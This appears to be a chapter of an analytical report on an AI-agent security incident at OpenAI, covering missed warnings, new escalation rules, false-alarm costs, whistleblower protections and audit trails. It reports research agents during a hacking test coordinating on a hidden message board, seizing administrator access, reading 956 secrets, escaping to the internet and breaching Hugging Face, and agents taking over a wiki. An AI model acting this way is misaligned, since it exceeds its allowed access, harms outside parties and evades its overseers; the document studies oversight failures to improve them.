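On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

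The warning failed here because the staff had the facts but misjudged their importance. A model taking a hacking test is supposed to hack something, so they may have mistaken suspicious activity for normal test behavior. The day before, agents had also gained administrator access to a shared internal service, but the responders apparently did not discover this until July. OpenAI has not said whom the on-call staff advised, or who had the authority to reject their advice.

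Late on 4 July, the agents' activity knocked that shared service offline. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the administrator-level compromise and opened a security incident. They took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and told the supplier about the flaw the next day. They handled the security hole quickly and competently.

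But the leaders did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, although on-call staff had traced an alert to such a board only eight days earlier. The leaders could have kept the tests closed, but the information that would have given them a reason to do so had not reached them. When engineers rebuilt the service, they accidentally wiped the message board, which removed the clearest sign of the problem from the working system.

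OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, giving the models the same kind of test in a repaired environment. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. Repairing the hole would probably have been enough if one flaw had caused the trouble, but these models had learned over several weeks to look for ways around their restrictions.

From then until 19 July, the warning chain failed at the step of noticing the problem. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

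The alert that finally led people to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Even on that day, when people noticed the problem, understood it and could stop the runs, they acted too late to protect their own systems.

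On 20 July, after the two companies compared notes, OpenAI concluded that it was probably investigating the same event as Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July in a post that also promised a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

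This timeline partly answers an earlier question about drift. Some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' messages before the breach, but it is still unknown whether they had grown used to such behaviour. The timeline comes from OpenAI itself. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and its remit excluded the earlier training incidents and the company's own inquiry.

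### Better safeguards on products than on research

At OpenAI in July 2026, ChatGPT and the company's other products had better safeguards than the research tests did. If growth and commerce weaken control, one might expect the worst failures in the products, because they have the most users and the most pressing deadlines.

OpenAI's products have filters that detect and block dangerous hacking requests, and standing instructions for the model to stay within its bounds. In the coding product Codex, a second model can also review risky actions before the first one carries them out. The July tests had none of these protections except some short, generic instructions.

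When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. In preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI produced these results itself and already knew what to look for, but even a much smaller effect would have mattered.

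OpenAI had a good reason to leave some of the protection off. It wanted to know the most its models could do before deciding how to protect the public from them, and a filter that refuses hacking requests would have kept a hacking test from measuring that. This reason does not apply to monitoring, because a program can read a model's written reasoning and warn a human without changing the model's score. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests of this kind.

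Before July, OpenAI monitored most of its employees' use of coding agents and many of its frontier training runs, but not these tests. In August, it explained that it had monitored the kinds of work it considered riskiest. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

People who think engineering discipline strengthens control can therefore cite this case as support. OpenAI had already built controls for its products that would probably have helped. On this view, the remedy is to bring the same discipline into research.

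Critics of rapid growth can reply that the research tests were no longer small. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI was running research on an industrial scale while still treating an internal test as harmless to outsiders. Both sides are partly right, and the case suggests a more precise version of the critics' argument, that control is weakest in work that has grown quickly but has no customers to demand safeguards.

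Some engineering practices had reached the research side, but they were not enough. On 27 June, OpenAI had automated alerts and on-call staff, as advocates of engineering discipline recommend. The rota meant that someone saw the evidence, but it could not ensure that they knew how serious it was for agents to talk to one another without permission.

### The new escalation rules

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 already referred to a written plan for responding to AI safety incidents and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Having two plans may have contributed to the failure of 5 July, when staff opened a security incident and handled it as one. OpenAI now acknowledges that agent misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security.

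The company announced a set of changes in August. Some were in use by the end of that month, and others were still plans.

| Change | Link it should repair | What it involves | State in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Recognising | A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, with a response for each level | In development |
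| Named responders | Knowing whom to tell | A clearer statement of which safety, security and other teams must join a response | In preparation |
| Decision rights | Reaching authority | Rules on who may pause or end work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | In preparation |
| Round-the-clock paging | Reaching authority | A call to safety, security and research staff at any hour after the most severe alerts | In use |
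| 30-minute rule | Acting in time | A pause, unless staff can show conclusively that the alert is false | In use |
| Automatic stop | Acting in time | An end to the test if nobody answers the page quickly | In development |

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. Once paged, staff have another 30 minutes to prove a severe alarm false. If both steps take the full time, about an hour passes between detection and the pause. In August OpenAI was also developing tools to halt tests quickly, but a faster halt would do little to shorten that hour.

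On 19 July, a response within an hour of the 12:03 alert would have been fast enough to stop the tests before agents read the stored secrets. If staff had paused the tests after 30 minutes, they would have had about two hours to spare.

The rule might also have changed the outcome on 27 June. The on-call staff had traced the alert to real activity by agents, so they did not think it was false. They let the run continue because the activity did not seem serious enough to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to pause, because staff must decide whether the alert is false, not whether they think a real breach is harmless. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts. If the monitoring tool or the staff had given the June alert a lower rating, they could still have made the same mistake. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on the severity triggers, which OpenAI was still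 writing in August.

It is harder to apply a response deadline to warnings like the one in late May, because it came from people and the 30-minute rule starts when a monitor pages someone. OpenAI says its new protocol will also cover misbehaviour that employees spot, but it has not published a deadline for answering them.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because the company had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Even if the estimate is right, an internal team had seen the first signs six weeks before the break-in, so passing on what people already knew would have helped far more in July than better monitors.

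The published rules also leave gaps. OpenAI writes that the teams are "expected" to pause the activity, and that the people it pages have the option to end an experiment. It pages three teams at once but doesn't say who decides if they disagree. Each team may also assume that another is dealing with the page. Naming one person on duty with the authority to stop the run alone would avoid this.

The right to approve a restart deserves as much attention as the right to stop. OpenAI did stop some work on 5 July, but its decision to resume two days later led to the damage. A sensible rule would require the approver to ask other teams what they have seen and to write down why the cause will not recur. OpenAI has promised to clarify who approves restarts, but has not said what that person must check.

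### The cost of false alarms

A rule that favours stopping becomes disruptive if most alarms are false. In guidance for developers whose model use it monitors, OpenAI says that a flag only means somebody should review what an agent did, and that the monitoring system can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

The following figures are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose a lab runs a million agent sessions a week, and 10 of them involve a real breach of a critical boundary. Its monitor catches 90% of real breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. Each week it produces:

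- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

The monitor raises no alert in 99.9% of harmless sessions, but breaches are so rare that fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Staff would receive an alert about every ten minutes, day and night, and could not investigate each one properly within half an hour.

Now suppose that a slower and more expensive program checks every alert before it reaches staff, and passes on 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. Staff then receive about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones a week, or between two and three a day, and almost half of them are real. But the lab now misses about 2 of the 10 real breaches instead of 1. It could miss more, because a breach that is hard for one program to recognise may be hard for the other as well. OpenAI's system works in this general way, with detectors that are cheap to run passing what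 they flag to more powerful automated investigators.

Suppose, finally, that staff can rule out 8 of the 10 false alerts within 30 minutes but have to pause a run for each of the other 2. If each pause idles 10,000 chips for six hours at $3 per chip per hour, it costs $180,000. Two a week would cost about $19 million a year. For a lab that spends billions of dollars on computing, that is a small price for preventing even one serious breach. Without the second check, pausing for every fifth false alert would mean 200 pauses a week, at a cost of nearly $1.9 billion a year.

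The greater harm may be that people stop paying attention to alerts. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported in 2013 that between 85% and 99% of alarms from medical devices needed no action by staff, and that nurses and doctors who heard too many of them turned alarms down, switched them off or stopped responding. Some patients died as a result. A lab's on-call engineer faces the same temptation, and pausing a run will also annoy colleagues who need it to finish. Under the 30-minute rule, she has a reason to pause when she is unsure, but everyone who wants the run to continue also has a reason to press her to call the alert false.

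The same point counts in favour of the on-call staff of 27 June. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts they handled that month, or how many led to nothing. The decision to let the run continue looks careless if there were only two, but with two thousand it looks like the ordinary result of a system that overloaded the people running it.

### Lost warnings and unwelcome ones

OpenAI accepts some of the blame. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day it changed "could have" to "should have". It also said in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. But it attributes the incident mainly to the models' misbehaviour, safeguards that did not cover internal tests, and an unusual combination of circumstances. Better training, monitoring and procedures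 could correct all of these faults.

Reporters read the same timeline more harshly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states flatly that OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the open internet.

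By OpenAI's account, a team knew in May, but the news had not reached anyone with the authority to act, so in that sense the company did not know. This is a fair description of a broken reporting chain, but it is a poor excuse because the company was responsible for building that chain.

The *New York Times* reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach to ask for closer monitoring of tests. They said that no new security measures followed. This case is harder to reconcile with the idea that warnings got lost, because the warning passed through the first four links. The employees noticed the gap, understood it, knew whom to tell and reached people with authority, who decided to carry on.

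Pachocki's explanation may still be true, since executives who underestimated the models would naturally have thought such a warning exaggerated. But they can't say that nobody had raised the matter. The emails show that the lack of monitoring was a choice that someone senior had the chance to reconsider. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI companies, concluded that OpenAI's management should be replaced. But the emails do not establish that the executives foresaw anything like the attack on Hugging Face, and a general worry about monitoring is easier to dismiss than a report that agents are on the internet.

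A Chinese summary of the same report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that outside security researchers had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages, source code and users' chat logs, and that OpenAI did not at first take their reports seriously. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of a security company, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown enormously in four years and cared more about beating its rivals than strengthening its infrastructure. Employees said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most daily security decisions, with little involvement from Altman.

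OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and acts immediately when outside researchers report a flaw. He also said that the company needed to improve faster. A reporting channel reasonably answers the complaint that staff did not know whom to tell, but it does not answer the two employees, who had written directly to top executives.

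Another case raises the same doubt. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Two days later, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that the agents' efforts to evade safeguards had been more extensive than the company had disclosed.

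Severity triggers, named responders and paging can spread a warning that would otherwise stay within one team, and OpenAI's changes are well designed for that. They help less when an executive has heard the warning and still prefers to keep the launch date. The 30-minute rule partly helps in that case, because it allows staff to pause a run without first persuading an executive. But it applies to alarms during a run and would not have covered an email about the lack of monitoring.

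The new rules also depend on employees being willing to report what they see. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who dispute OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them, say their former colleagues are now "afraid to speak" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the breach. If the three are right, the next team to see something strange may not report it.

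## What happens when employees object

The warning about monitoring that the two OpenAI employees emailed to top executives reached them, but the employees say it changed nothing. Once managers know an employee's objection and disagree with it, she has to decide what to do next.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to argue. At a lab, an employee who chooses voice can argue with her managers, go to the board, report the company to a regulator or speak publicly. If she resigns and publishes her reasons, she uses both exit and voice.

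Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even after lorries began to compete with them. The customers who cared most about service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, while public money covered the lost income. A lab with eager investors could lose its most worried researchers in the same way and be under little pressure to change. But managers also listen more to employees who might leave, so objections carry little weight when employees have no way to leave.

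The most effective threat of exit at a frontier lab came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and most employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He was back within five days. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the employees' equity stood to be worth millions of dollars if the company were run as a more conventional start-up. Employees can evidently overrule a board, at least when nearly all of them agree and their financial interests favor the same outcome.

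### What growth changes for an objector

An employee who objects can argue directly with the person who decides in a group of ten, but in a company of 5,300 the objection may have to go through several managers, any of whom can soften it or fail to pass it on. The larger company also loses less if that employee leaves.

Large labs also restrict information more tightly. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited knowledge of sensitive projects to staff with specific clearance, after it suspected a Chinese rival of copying its models. This is ordinary security practice, but a researcher who sees only her own part of a project may suspect that the whole is unsafe without being able to show it. If she reports her concern anonymously, she is also easier to identify when few people have seen the evidence.

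Equity makes leaving expensive for employees, and a lab's growth raises that cost without any change to their contracts. They usually earn their shares gradually, or "vest" them, over several years. If a researcher receives shares worth $400,000 that vest evenly over four years, and the company's value rises tenfold in the first two, resigning at that point costs her $2 million in unvested shares. It would have cost her $200,000 if the value had not changed.

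A stock market listing, which Anthropic is now seeking, partly reduces a company's financial leverage over employees who object. Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. After a listing, once any initial restrictions end, they can sell their vested shares without the company's help, and those who have sold have less to fear from their employer.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

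Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at the company, refused when he resigned that April, even though he could lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, the company had dropped the clause, promised not to cancel vested equity and released former employees from the agreement, except where it bound both sides. The terms and their withdrawal are established, but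 how much Altman knew remains in dispute. Outsiders can infer little from the silence of people who left before then.

Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer, doubts in *Is OpenAI OK?* that the withdrawal restored employees' confidence. He maintains that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still bar former staff from selling their vested equity. If so, the company could make the equity worthless to a critic without cancelling it.

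On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity.
- An anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
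- A culture in which staff may criticise the company openly, provided they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It had also set up an anonymous hotline. Platformer complained that the signers offered few details, but acknowledged that their agreements might have prevented them from saying more. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later admitted to the unreviewed test in India. The allegation had seemed poorly supported in June 2024, but it was largely right.

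After a major security incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, sent the board a memo on protecting the company's secrets from espionage. According to *OpenAI #8*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, he says the human resources department gave him an official warning for it. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a safety document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

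Others left because they could not publish what they wanted. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of artificial general intelligence, and told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage gave a similar reason when he left that October. Fortune (2024) reported that he also thought he would be more persuasive outside the industry, because people often dismiss its warnings as hype. He was on good enough terms with Altman to show him a draft of his farewell essay, so his complaint about publishing limits probably did not come from a grudge.

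### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the most advanced AI development, according to NPR. A joint letter protects its signers better than an individual complaint would, because a lab can hardly fire a thousand people for signing it.

Jacob Coxon acted alone when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the start of his public statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity was due to vest,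 according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). The timing counters the suspicion that critics speak up only once they are rich, though it does not show that his criticism is right.

Senior colleagues largely agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei then published a plan under which the company would keep building.

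These replies suggest that Anthropic's staff could speak freely, since Hubinger kept his job after contradicting any reassurance the company might have wanted to give. They also show that free speech can achieve little by itself. Coxon objected to the company's whole strategy, which its leaders had chosen with the risks in mind. They believed that rivals would carry on if Anthropic stopped, and no internal complaint could change what the rivals did.

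### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three people who "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

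The three identified themselves and gave their account on 8 October. Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed them or what their jobs were. The table lists the reasons they say the company gave them.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Safety research; technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
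| Mikita Balesni | Safety research; worked on the company's own investigation of the attack | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

Korbak says he was told the reason for his firing only in conversation, without details of what he had said or when. Forlini reports that the three also denied in their joint letter telling the news site *The Information* about worries over OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra. They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

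OpenAI called the three employees' conduct a "significant breach of trust". It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company released, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also strongly agreed with the three that OpenAI should keep its models open to monitoring and continue to work with outside assessors.

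Both accounts could be true. An employee can raise good concerns and also break a sensible rule about documents, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI has published no specifics, which may be prudent when it is discussing former staff, but that doesn't explain why it would give Korbak nothing in writing. The Safety and Security Committee could settle much of the argument by reading the investigation and saying whether the evidence justified the penalty.

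The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of the outside assessors working inside the company. The three also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up, which is much harder to check. Employees who saw a security guard walk METR's main contact out of the building may well say less to the next assessor, whatever the contact had done.

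### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

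*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, sets out her rights and those of other employees.

| | SB 53 | General Californian labour law | EU whistleblowing directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees | All employees in California | Employees with contracts under EU law |
| What they may report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any state or federal law, including SB 53 | A breach of the EU's AI Act, from August 2026 |
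| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee able to investigate | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague able to investigate | The company or a competent authority |
| The press or public | Not on the list | Not on the list | In limited cases, such as imminent danger |

A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. Every quarter it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If the two OpenAI employees had used such a channel instead of email, and their warning had met the law's test, managers could not lawfully have kept it from the board.

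A data engineer or a pretraining researcher like Coxon may not count as a covered employee under SB 53. Neither SB 53 nor the general law lists journalists, the public or an outside evaluator such as METR among the people an employee may tell. SB 53's danger test also excludes serious harm below the catastrophic level, such as harm caused by a model that flatters unstable users.

The general law fills one gap. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so the general law protects any employee in California who reports that her company has broken its framework. This protection weakens if the company reduces the commitments in its framework. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, an Anthropic employee who thought the company had wrongly failed to pause might have pointed to its policy. Version 3.0 of that policy removed the implied promise to pause, so an employee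 with the same complaint now would have no breach to report.

It is still unclear whether the attorney general will act on such reports. On 16 November 2026 the office sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The suit shows that the office is willing to confront a lab, but the first news coverage did not mention a whistleblower.

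In Europe, the AI Office, which enforces the rules for the largest models, takes reports from insiders through an online tool. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind staff of their whistleblowing policy every year. The EU's whistleblower directive lets someone go public if the authorities fail to act in time, which is more than California allows. Its reach among the people who train frontier models is limited because most of them work in California or in London, and Britain has a separate whistleblowing law.

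Staff can judge an internal reporting channel only if they know who reads the reports and what happens next. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found that of seven companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the scandal over its exit terms. The EU code suggests that companies publish the policy on their websites but accepts other ways of making it available to workers, so a signatory can comply without letting outsiders read it.

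### Whether to stay or leave

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter, which called for better protection for people inside the labs. On 8 October 2026, he told safety-minded staff to leave. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that insiders have real reasons to stay, including far more information and resources than the public has. He was also recruiting researchers for his non-profit, LawZero, which had just secured over $200 million from the Canadian and German governments.

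Some of the history supports him. Training models on people's ratings began partly as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT a usable product. Gwern draws the opposite lesson for the companies, that a lab that wants better models should hire safety researchers. If both are right, a safety researcher at a lab may make its current model safer while helping the company build the next one sooner.

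The best argument for staying is that only insiders can see unreleased models, change how they are trained, and stop a training run in the middle of the night. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk for a grant-maker, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). No outside critic has that kind of influence over how a model behaves. If everyone who shares Bengio's worries left, the people who respond to alarms under OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be those who worry least.

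Employees who leave can also speed up the race between laboratories. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 after disagreements that were partly about safety, then built one of its strongest competitors.

Hirschman saw a trap in the argument for staying. He asked why officials who opposed the Vietnam War had remained in President Johnson's government. An official who resigned would still be affected by the war, so each could tell himself that he did more good inside, and his presence seemed to matter more as the war got worse. Johnson, meanwhile, learned to live with his critics. He reportedly greeted one doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and everyone could discount Moyers's objections because they expected them. Coxon described something similar among his colleagues, who he said had accepted the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

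An employee can avoid the trap by deciding in advance what would make her leave, and telling someone. Her job also matters. A pretraining researcher who stays makes the next model more capable, whether or not anyone listens to his objections. Someone who builds the monitors that page staff during a test is harder to replace with a person who cares as much, and her work does less to speed up development. Bengio's advice seems right for many pretraining researchers but doubtful for many people who build monitors.

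Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he described former colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He thought the public would not support restraint unless it could see what the labs were doing, so he wanted to work on independent checks. Outside evaluators can criticise labs more freely than employees can, but they see only what a lab agrees to show them.

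### Security secrets and the freedom to warn

Labs have good reasons to keep secrets. An employee who publishes a flaw in the monitoring of Astra gives the public important information but also shows attackers where to look. The same is true of details of a biological test or the defences around model weights. OpenAI would be negligent if it let each of its thousands of employees decide alone which of these facts to release.

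Secrecy rules protect managers from embarrassment as well as protecting confidential information, and managers can rarely be trusted to separate the two motives in their own case. The "Right to Warn" signers agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. They insisted on the right to go public only while no such process existed or after it had failed.

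American intelligence agencies handle a harder version of this problem by controlling who receives the secret. A 1998 law lets their employees take an urgent concern involving classified information to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress, which gives them an option besides staying silent or going to the press. The route is imperfect. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld such a complaint from Congress.

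SB 53 follows the same principle, since the attorney general and federal authorities can receive confidential evidence. But a state lawyer may need weeks to understand a warning about a training run, and the run may end before then. METR could understand the warning in an afternoon, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells METR.

A lab could fix part of this without a new law. It could name an outside body with the right expertise, bind that body to secrecy and promise in writing not to punish staff who take warnings to it. For employees who deal with assessors as part of their jobs, it could also write down what they may share and record what they do share. If OpenAI had such a list and record for Korbak's dealings with METR, either side could use them to show whether he had shared more than he was allowed to.

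## Audit trails when AI agents do much of the work

A lab that records what its staff share with outside assessors should record changes to its models at least as carefully. To do that, it needs an audit trail, a protected record that people can use to reconstruct events.

Since 1997, federal rules on electronic records have required drug manufacturers in the United States to keep "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of what operators create, change or delete. A correction must not hide the earlier entry, so a technician who corrects a temperature reading leaves both readings in the file.

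An audit trail is easy to confuse with logs, documentation and monitoring. Suppose a coding agent switches off a filter at 2 a.m. that keeps dangerous chemistry out of a model's training data.

- A log is a list of raw events that software writes automatically. It would contain a line for the changed setting, among millions of other lines, and probably no reason for the change.
- Documentation is an account that people write afterwards, such as the safety report a lab publishes with a model. It can give reasons, but only those the writer remembers and chooses to include.
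- Monitoring means watching events as they happen. A monitor might alert an engineer to the change, but it need not keep anything once she has dealt with the alert.
- An audit trail would connect the change to the agent, the person who set the agent to work, whoever approved the change, and the training run that used the unfiltered data.

OpenAI warns developers that its monitoring may flag an action only after an agent has completed it, and advises them to preserve the agent's tool calls and their own application records. Documentation also becomes less reliable when agents do the work. A programmer can usually explain code she wrote a month ago, but she may never have understood code she asked an agent to write. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), one employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

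### The tests of an audit trail

An audit trail should pass five tests:

- It is complete. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covered more than 99.9% of their traffic, and the rest came from bespoke or local setups. A gap of 0.1% in an audit trail would leave out 10,000 of every ten million sessions, and people with unusual setups are often doing unusual work.
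- It is attributable. Each entry identifies one person or one agent, and for an agent it also identifies the person who gave the instruction.
- It is time-stamped, by a clock that the people and agents in the record cannot set. An approval at three o'clock for a change made at two is only a ratification.
- It is protected from those it records. They can add entries by doing things, but they cannot edit or delete any.
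- Someone reads it. Otherwise nobody will discover that it fails one of the other tests until an inquiry needs it.

OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers, and the incident showed the value of protecting records. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues could rebuild deleted pages because the wiki's edit history had survived. Inside OpenAI, however, engineers accidentally wiped the agents' message board when they repaired a service in July.

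### What a lab would have to record

To reconstruct one model's history, investigators would need at least seven kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, filters and the exact version that each training run used | Whether the model learned a behaviour from its training text |
| Code changes | The change, its author, the person who asked for it and the reviewer | What differs between a good version and a bad one |
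| Training configuration | Every setting, including what the model earned rewards for | Whether the lab trained the model as it intended |
| Evaluation results | Every test, including failed and abandoned ones, and the version of the model | What the lab knew before release |
| Exceptions | The rule, the reason for waiving it, who agreed and when the waiver ends | Who decided that the usual rule did not apply |
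| Approvals | The decision, its time and the evidence the approver had seen | Whether the approver understood the risk |
| Access | Every person, agent and outside party able to use the model or copy its weights, with dates | Who could have misused or stolen it |

The records also have to refer to one another, so that an investigator who starts with a released model can find the run that produced it, and from there the exact data, code and settings. Engineers can link the records with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone alters a single character of the file.

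Labs have already had trouble with two of the less obvious records. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* describes a training configuration error that OpenAI disclosed in May 2026. The company had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several GPT-5 models during training, which its policy forbids because grading might teach a model to hide its thinking. OpenAI had to know which models had trained with the wrong setting before it could check for harm, and it found no clear evidence of any.

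The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is about safeguards that did not apply to one group of users. A record of exceptions would show whether someone decided to leave the filters off, how long they stayed off, and what protection replaced them.

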